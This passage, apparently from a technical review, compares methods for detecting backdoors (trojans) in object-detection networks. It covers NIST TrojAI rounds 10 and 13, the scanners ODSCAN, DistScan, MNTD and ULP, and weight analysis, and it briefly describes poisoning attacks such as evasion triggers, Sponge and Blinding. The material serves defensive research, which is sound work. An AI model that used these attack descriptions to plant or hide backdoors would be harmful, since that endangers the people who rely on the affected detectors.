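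Among the other scanners, when using Django's list of class pairs, Neural Cleanse and Pixel had their best ROC-AUCs on Faster R-CNN. ODSCAN was more accurate on Faster R-CNN than on SSD for traffic signs and COCO, and equally accurate for DOTA, where it classified 14 of 15 models correctly for each detector. A weaker signal in clean images might make the right class pair harder to find without making the trigger harder to recover once the scanner has that pair.

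"Two-stage" describes how Faster R-CNN detects objects, but the PyTorch library's standard version trains both stages together by adding their losses. A direct test of the effect of joint training would be to train one group of Faster R-CNNs this way and another in separate steps, using the same poisoned images, and compare how strongly the target class appears on clean victims.

### Does spare capacity give a backdoor room to hide?

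Spare capacity is the part of a network's ability to learn patterns that its ordinary task doesn't use. An SSD trained to distinguish five traffic signs presumably has more spare capacity than the same SSD trained on COCO's 80 classes. How spare capacity affects trojan detection was one of NIST's two central questions for round 13. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told participants that the round's models had more spare capacity than those trained on COCO.

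Cheng and colleagues give two reasons why backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks. A larger network has more weights in which a backdoor can be hidden, which mainly affects scanners that analyse weights. It also makes high trigger specificity easier to achieve, which hinders trigger inversion.

NIST's question is about differences between datasets, and ODSCAN's results give some support to the idea that spare model capacity makes trojans harder to detect. Its accuracy was lower on traffic signs than on COCO for both SSD (84% against 94%) and Faster R-CNN (89% against 100%). However, round 13 also introduced injection attacks, localization attacks and triggers that work only under certain conditions, and any of these could explain the drop. Django's ROC-AUC on SSD was nearly the same on COCO (0.931) and traffic signs (0.916), and it reached 1.0 on DOTA, whose 18 classes should also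 leave spare capacity.

Capacity explains the gaps between designs even less well. ODSCAN made most of its errors on SSD, the smallest of the three, which should be the easiest design if more parameters made a backdoor harder to find. Parameter count is also a crude measure, since it does not measure how much of a network the ordinary task uses.

Reese and colleagues include two studies of capacity in their final report on TrojAI, and neither one tests an object detector. The first uses tiny networks that sort coloured dots on a plane into two classes. It records which neurons in a layer have a positive output for each dot. A layer of 8 neurons has 2⁸ = 256 possible on-off patterns, or 128 for each class if the classes share them equally. The study then measures how far a class falls short of using its share:

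inefficiency = Σ q · log₂ q − log₂(m/n),

where q is the frequency of each pattern that occurs, m the number of classes and n the number of possible patterns. If a class uses 32 patterns equally often, its inefficiency is −5 + 7 = 2. If a backdoor makes it use 64, the inefficiency falls to 1. The researchers expected trojaned networks to use more of their capacity and so to have lower inefficiency in the class that contains the trigger.

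For two triggers of different sizes, the measure changed in the expected direction in that class. When the trigger was 2.25 times as large, the change was 2.37 times as large. But the smallest change, about 0.45, was no larger than the shift of about 0.46 caused by retraining the same network from a new random start. On a harder pattern of interlocking spirals, the smallest changes were only about 0.03. The method also compares a trojaned network with a clean network trained on the same task, and a defender does not have that clean network.

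The second study applies a related measure to ResNet101 image classifiers from TrojAI's round 4. It examines four models in detail, one clean and three trojaned. Some levels of use in the early layers occur only in the trojaned models. But when the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, trojaned classes used less of those layers than clean classes, because the filter reduced the variety of colours. A backdoor can therefore raise or lower the use of capacity, depending on the trigger.

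These studies examine whether a backdoor detectably changes how a network uses its capacity. They don't test whether spare capacity makes a trigger harder to recover, which would require detectors that differ in little besides capacity. A researcher could train narrow and wide versions of one design on the same images with the same triggers, then run the same scanner on all of them.

A fair comparison of SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR could follow the same plan, with matched classes, triggers and attack success rates, and thresholds fixed in advance. It would need many more models than either study had. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 88% from one of 98%, a researcher would need about 100 trojaned detectors of each design. NIST holds another 384 models from round 13 in its test and holdout sets, so breaking down existing results by design would be an easier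 first step.

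## How do scanners fare in blind tests, and do methods without trigger inversion do better?

Researchers can unintentionally overfit a scanner when they develop and evaluate it on the same models. TrojAI reduces this risk by testing scanners on models their developers never see. Two rounds used object detectors, round 10 in August 2022 and round 13 in February 2023. ODSCAN came a close second in round 10 and won round 13 by a wide margin. A simple classifier that learned from example models did as well as ODSCAN in round 10 but performed close to chance in round 13.

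### How TrojAI keeps its test models hidden

A team packages its scanner and all the software it needs into a single file, called a container, and sends it to NIST. As Reese and colleagues describe, NIST runs the container on the hidden models inside a virtual machine without a network connection. The scanner cannot send the models out, so the team cannot study a suspicious one by hand.

Each round has a public training set, a hidden test set for the leaderboard, and a hidden holdout set. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and saw their score each time, so they could tune a scanner to the test set by trial and error. NIST can use the holdout set to check for this. NIST also selected which models to include. It left 1,119 out of round 13, either because they were not accurate enough or because it had more than it needed.

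The leaderboard lists two measures, ROC-AUC and cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, a scanner gives each model a probability of being trojaned, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.69. If a scanner gives its verdict a probability of 0.95, its loss on that model is 0.05 when it is right and 3.0 when it is wrong. TrojAI first used cross-entropy as the main measure but later switched to ROC-AUC, because many scanners ranked the models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

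### The results of rounds 10 and 13

The table combines NIST's description of round 13 with the model counts from Reese and colleagues and the leaderboard scores from Cheng and colleagues.

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs | synthetic traffic signs, DOTA aerial photographs |
| Detectors | SSD, Faster R-CNN | SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR |
| Attacks | misclassification, evasion | misclassification, evasion, injection, localization |
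| Training, test and holdout models | 144, 144, 144 | 121, 185, 180 |
| ODSCAN: ROC-AUC | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| ODSCAN: cross-entropy | 0.212 | 0.283 |
| Best other entry: ROC-AUC | 0.963 | 0.763 |
| Best other entry: cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.585 |

The gap of 0.012 between first and second place in round 10 is tiny. If half of the 144 test models are trojaned, ranking one trojaned model below every clean model lowers the ROC-AUC by 1/72, or 0.014, which is more than the gap. The gap of 0.163 in round 13 is what about 15 such misrankings would produce, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 21.4% lead that Cheng and colleagues report is the ratio of the two scores. ODSCAN was also the only entry to meet round 13's goal of a cross-entropy below 0.34, and it took an average of 431 seconds per model. The runner-up's cross-entropy of 0.585 is only slightly better than the result of giving every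 model a 0.5 probability of being trojaned.

ODSCAN's two measures are consistent if Cheng and colleagues submitted the fixed scores of 0.95 and 0.05 that they used in their own tests. In that case, its cross-entropy corresponds to errors on about 5% of the models in round 10 and 8% in round 13.

### Did one method fall from 0.963 to 0.763?

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the winner of round 10 had combined trigger inversion with a meta-classifier, a classifier trained on many clean and trojaned models. They reported that its performance fell from 0.963 to 0.763 in round 13, and took this as evidence that ODSCAN generalises better.

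The final report contradicts this account. Reese and colleagues credit Purdue, the team behind ODSCAN, with the best trigger-inversion result in round 10, a ROC-AUC of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.17, which match the winner's scores after rounding. The Purdue team's part of the report describes the winning entry as a customised version of ODSCAN. The suspicion could still be partly right, since the customised version may have included a meta-classifier.

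The runner-up in round 13 appears to be a different system. A method from the SRI International team scored 0.76 with a cross-entropy of 0.59 in that round, which matches the runner-up's 0.763 and 0.585. If so, the scores of 0.963 and 0.763 come from different teams' scanners, and the difference doesn't measure how much either scanner's score fell between the rounds.

### How many models, and how much time?

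The sources also disagree about the size of round 13.

| Source | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's data documentation | 128 | 192 | 192 |
| Reese and colleagues | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 185 | not given | not given |

The figure of 185 training models is almost certainly the size of the test set. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison covers 121 detectors from round 13, 91 trained on traffic signs and 30 on aerial photographs. They also give a total of 594 models for the two rounds, which equals the sum of the training and test sets in the final report (144 + 144 + 121 + 185). It is unclear why NIST's documentation has slightly higher numbers, but it may describe the round as first planned, before NIST withdrew some models.

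The time limit matters more, because it determines which scanners could have competed. NIST gives 10 minutes per model, while Shen and colleagues give 30. Django's average scan time would have exceeded a 30-minute limit only for Faster R-CNN, but it would have exceeded a 10-minute limit for SSD as well.

NIST's page is the natural authority on the time limit, but a figure in the final report may conflict with it. A weight-analysis entry took 123,545 seconds to evaluate all the models in round 13, which is more than 640 seconds per model even if there were 192 models. If that run took place on NIST's server, the limit must have been longer than 10 minutes at some point. ODSCAN would have met either limit.

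### Finding a backdoor in the weights

Weight analysis treats a trained network as a long list of numbers and looks for patterns that distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. It never runs the network on an image. The simplest version in the final report is a logistic regression, which computes

probability of a trojan = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · θ + b)),

where θ is the list of the detector's weights, and w and b are numbers learned from example models. A detector has tens of millions of weights, so the method first has to discard most of them. It subtracts the weights of a reference model and rescales the differences. It then keeps the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the training models and, within those, the 1,000 best individual weights.

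Subtracting a reference model helps here because NIST made its detectors by further training public ones. The difference shows what that training changed, including any backdoor.

Reese and colleagues tested seven variants of this method in both rounds, so their results are a much better guide to the effect of the harder round than those of the two leaderboard runners-up.

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
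|---|---|---|
| Main variant: ROC-AUC | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Main variant: cross-entropy | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| All seven variants: ROC-AUC | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.56 |

In round 10, a linear formula did as well as the best trigger inversion method. In round 13, it did about as well as guessing, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 means it was often confidently wrong.

The size of the detectors, which Cheng and colleagues blame for the drop, cannot be the only cause, because SSD and Faster R-CNN appeared in both rounds. The round 13 detectors also differed from each other in many more ways unrelated to backdoors, such as the number of classes and the kind of image, and there were fewer examples of each kind of detector to learn from.

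When there are few example models, a method that picks the weights that best separate trojaned from clean models can pick meaningless ones. Cheng and colleagues' comparison includes 12 trojaned and 16 clean Faster R-CNNs from round 13, the traffic-sign models. If the backdoor does not affect a weight, its values in these 28 models come in random order. The chance that all 12 trojaned values lie above all 16 clean ones, or all below, is 2 in 30.4 million. Faster R-CNN has about 44 million weights, so roughly three of them would separate the models perfectly by luck. With the 36 trojaned and 36 clean Faster R-CNNs of round 10, the chance is 2 in about 4 × 10²⁰, so no weight would be expected to do so.

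### Factorising the weight matrices

Another drawback of individual weights is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. An attacker can swap two neurons, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A classifier that relies on the weight in a particular position would then use the wrong weight.

Matrix factorisation avoids this. Singular value decomposition writes a layer's weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ contains non-negative numbers called singular values. Reordering the rows or columns of W doesn't change these values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, whichever row comes first.

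The ICSI team fed singular values and simpler statistics, such as the mean and spread of each layer's weights, to an ordinary classifier, which reached a ROC-AUC of 0.75 in round 13. Reese and colleagues list six other rounds for this method, covering malware detection, language and game-playing agents, and it scored 0.95 or more in five of them. Cheng and colleagues reported a best result of 0.694 for weight analysis in round 13, so the ICSI entry may be later.

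The SRI team summarised each layer by histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, which are also independent of neuron order, and scored 0.88 in round 10. For round 13, it tried the gradients of the weights on images with triggers and scored 0.51. It scored 0.76 in that round by recording how often the detector confused each class with each other class on such images, then classifying the resulting table with a neural network trained on example models. This suggests that a detector's mistakes were more informative than its weights in round 13, at least with so few examples to learn from.

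### MNTD and ULP

Two older meta-classifiers, MNTD and ULP, also work from behaviour. Both learn a small set of artificial test images and classify a model by its outputs on them. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested both on TrojAI's object detectors with five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the models after training on the rest. The table gives the ROC-AUCs.

| Dataset and detector | Models | MNTD | ULP |
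|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, SSD | 32 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 28 | 0.660 | 0.571 |
| Traffic signs, DETR | 31 | 0.580 | 0.548 |
| COCO, SSD | 72 | 0.727 | 0.607 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 72 | 0.906 | 0.714 |
| DOTA, SSD | 15 | 0.813 | 0.527 |
| DOTA, Faster R-CNN | 15 | 0.766 | 0.616 |

Both methods had their lowest traffic-sign scores on DETR, but this is weak evidence that transformers are harder to scan. With 31 models, a score of 0.58 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, and the scores for SSD and Faster R-CNN fall within that range. DETR models are also available only for traffic signs, where MNTD did worse than on the other datasets for every detector design that allows the comparison.

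Cheng and colleagues attribute the weak traffic-sign results to the data. All COCO models learned the same classes from the same photographs, whereas each traffic-sign model learned a few signs out of thousands. A test image that reveals a backdoor in one traffic-sign model may therefore not work on another. This explanation fits MNTD's results better than ULP's, since ULP was also weak on the COCO SSDs and on DOTA.

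A trained meta-classifier needs only a few seconds to scan a model, but training it requires many clean and trojaned detectors similar to the one under inspection. Participants in TrojAI received such a collection, but a defender who has downloaded a single detector usually doesn't have one.

### Comparing the two stages of a detector

Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, looked for backdoors by measuring disagreement between the two parts of a two-stage detector. If a backdoor sits mainly in Faster R-CNN's classifier, the region proposal network may still mark a stop sign as an object while the classifier calls it background. The method, called module inconsistency analysis, flags a detector if the disagreement is too large.

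Zhang considered only evasion attacks by someone who can poison the training data but not control the training. The attacker places the trigger on the centre of an object and shrinks that object's labelled box to zero width and height. The experiments covered four designs: Faster R-CNN with and without a feature pyramid (which combines feature maps of several sizes), Mask R-CNN and Double-Head R-CNN. Zhang reports high detection accuracy on all four.

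Zhang also uses the comparison to decide which part to repair, resetting the weights of the more inconsistent part and then briefly training the whole detector on clean images. This improved backdoor removal by about 90% over training on clean images alone and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 4%.

All four designs have two stages. The method compares a detector's proposal network with its classifier, so in this form it cannot examine SSD or DETR, which have no proposal network. The conflict that Zhang describes arises when the trigger is present, but the defender has only clean images, so detection also depends on some of the conflict remaining without the trigger.

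Wang and colleagues tested the method on Faster R-CNN with three attacks that affect the whole scene: the two versions of Detector Collapse (Sponge, which floods the output with false objects, and Blinding, which hides real ones) and BadDet's global misclassification. Each row covers 18 clean and 18 trojaned models. DistScan is Wang and colleagues' own scanner.

| Attack and dataset | Module inconsistency: accuracy | Module inconsistency: ROC-AUC | DistScan: accuracy | DistScan: ROC-AUC |
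|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, VOC | 50% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Sponge, COCO | 50% | 0.00 | 92% | 0.91 |
| Blinding, VOC | 89% | 0.79 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Blinding, COCO | 78% | 0.60 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 86% | 0.91 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 58% | 0.40 | 100% | 1.00 |

ODSCAN's accuracy was 50% in every row, because it labelled all models clean.

Module inconsistency analysis did best on Blinding, the attack closest to the one it was designed for, and on global misclassification with VOC. Its score of 0.00 on Sponge means that every trojaned model was less inconsistent than every clean one, so the measure separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that Sponge removes the signal because it corrupts the box predictions and the classification together, but a scanner with no signal would score about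 0.5. A test that flagged both unusually high and unusually low inconsistency might have caught these models. It would need clean detectors to establish the normal range, and the other two attacks would still be difficult to detect on COCO.

### Counting the classes of candidate boxes

DistScan, by Wang and colleagues, bases its whole verdict on backdoor leakage and never searches for a trigger. Django and ODSCAN use the same side effect to shorten their lists of class pairs.

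The scanner runs the detector on clean images and collects the predictions before NMS. It discards those with a confidence below 0.0005, counts how often each class occurs among the rest, and divides by the total. The result is a distribution B over the classes. The same calculation on the labelled objects in the training data gives a reference distribution R. DistScan measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

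JS(B, R) = ½ Σ B · ln(B/M) + ½ Σ R · ln(R/M), with M = (B + R)/2,

where the sums run over all classes. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or 0.69.

Suppose a training set consists of 60% people, 30% cars and 10% buses. A clean detector might predict them in shares of 58%, 31% and 11%, which gives a divergence of 0.0002. A detector with a backdoor that turns objects into buses might predict 45%, 25% and 30%, which gives 0.033, more than a hundred times as much. These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues observed shifts of this kind. Attacks with a target class made detectors predict that class more often, while BadDet's disappearance attack made them predict its chosen class less often. Sponge and Blinding shifted the shares of many classes at once.

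The main test covered 288 models, half Faster R-CNNs and half YOLOv5s, on VOC and COCO. DistScan's accuracy was about 97%, and on Faster R-CNN it was 27 percentage points more accurate than module inconsistency analysis. A further test on VOC added DETR, YOLOv8 and more BadDet attacks. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC in that test was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for module inconsistency analysis. The 0.73 figure presumably covers only the new attacks on Faster R-CNN, because module inconsistency analysis does not apply to the other designs. DETR has no NMS step, so DistScan presumably counts the predictions of DETR's 100 queries.

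The method's accuracy depends heavily on the confidence cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced accuracy on Faster R-CNNs trained on COCO from 95% to 68%, and with no cut-off it was 50%. Without one, every class has the same number of predictions, because Faster R-CNN scores every class in every proposal. Wang and colleagues compared five cut-offs on the same models they report results for, so their choice might not work as well on a different detector.

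DistScan also relies on accurate class counts. An attacker who supplies them with the model can alter them to match the detector's shifted predictions. The attacks in the main test disrupt whole scenes, which should shift the class frequencies strongly. A TrojAI backdoor that changes one traffic sign into another, planted with as little as 0.1% of the training data, would probably shift them much less.

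### Checking images while the detector is in use

TRACE, the method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, checks each image that reaches a deployed detector for a trigger, rather than checking whether the detector itself is trojaned. It doesn't need the detector's weights or intermediate predictions.

TRACE makes several altered copies of the image, some with a changed background and some with new detail in the foreground, and measures how much the confidence of the detected objects varies. It relies on images with a trigger giving more consistent results than clean ones when the background changes, and less consistent results when the foreground changes. The paper reports a ROC-AUC about 30% higher than earlier defences.

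This figure cannot be compared with ODSCAN's, because TRACE classifies images and ODSCAN classifies models. TRACE can stop an attack even if no one has found the backdoor, but it has to run the detector several times on every image, which is a lot of computation for a car's camera. A scanner runs once, before anyone uses the detector.

### The final report's verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when similar reference models are available, but is much less effective on large and complex ones. They consider trigger inversion more powerful but more computationally demanding.

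Round 13 supports this ranking for object detectors, with 0.93 for ODSCAN and 0.75 for the best weight analysis in the final report. Round 10 does not, because both approaches reached 0.96. On the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11, the linear weight classifier scored 0.99, while the only inversion result in the final report is 0.86. The similarity between the example models and the inspected model seems to matter at least as much as the inspected model's size.

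Trigger inversion also has an advantage that accuracy does not measure, because it produces a patch that the defender can stamp on an image to see the detector fail. Weight analysis gives only a probability. The TrojAI team Perspecta-IUB therefore suggests using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. This would have worked well in round 10. In round 13, a screen as weak as the linear classifier would have either missed many trojaned detectors or sent nearly every model to the slow scanner.
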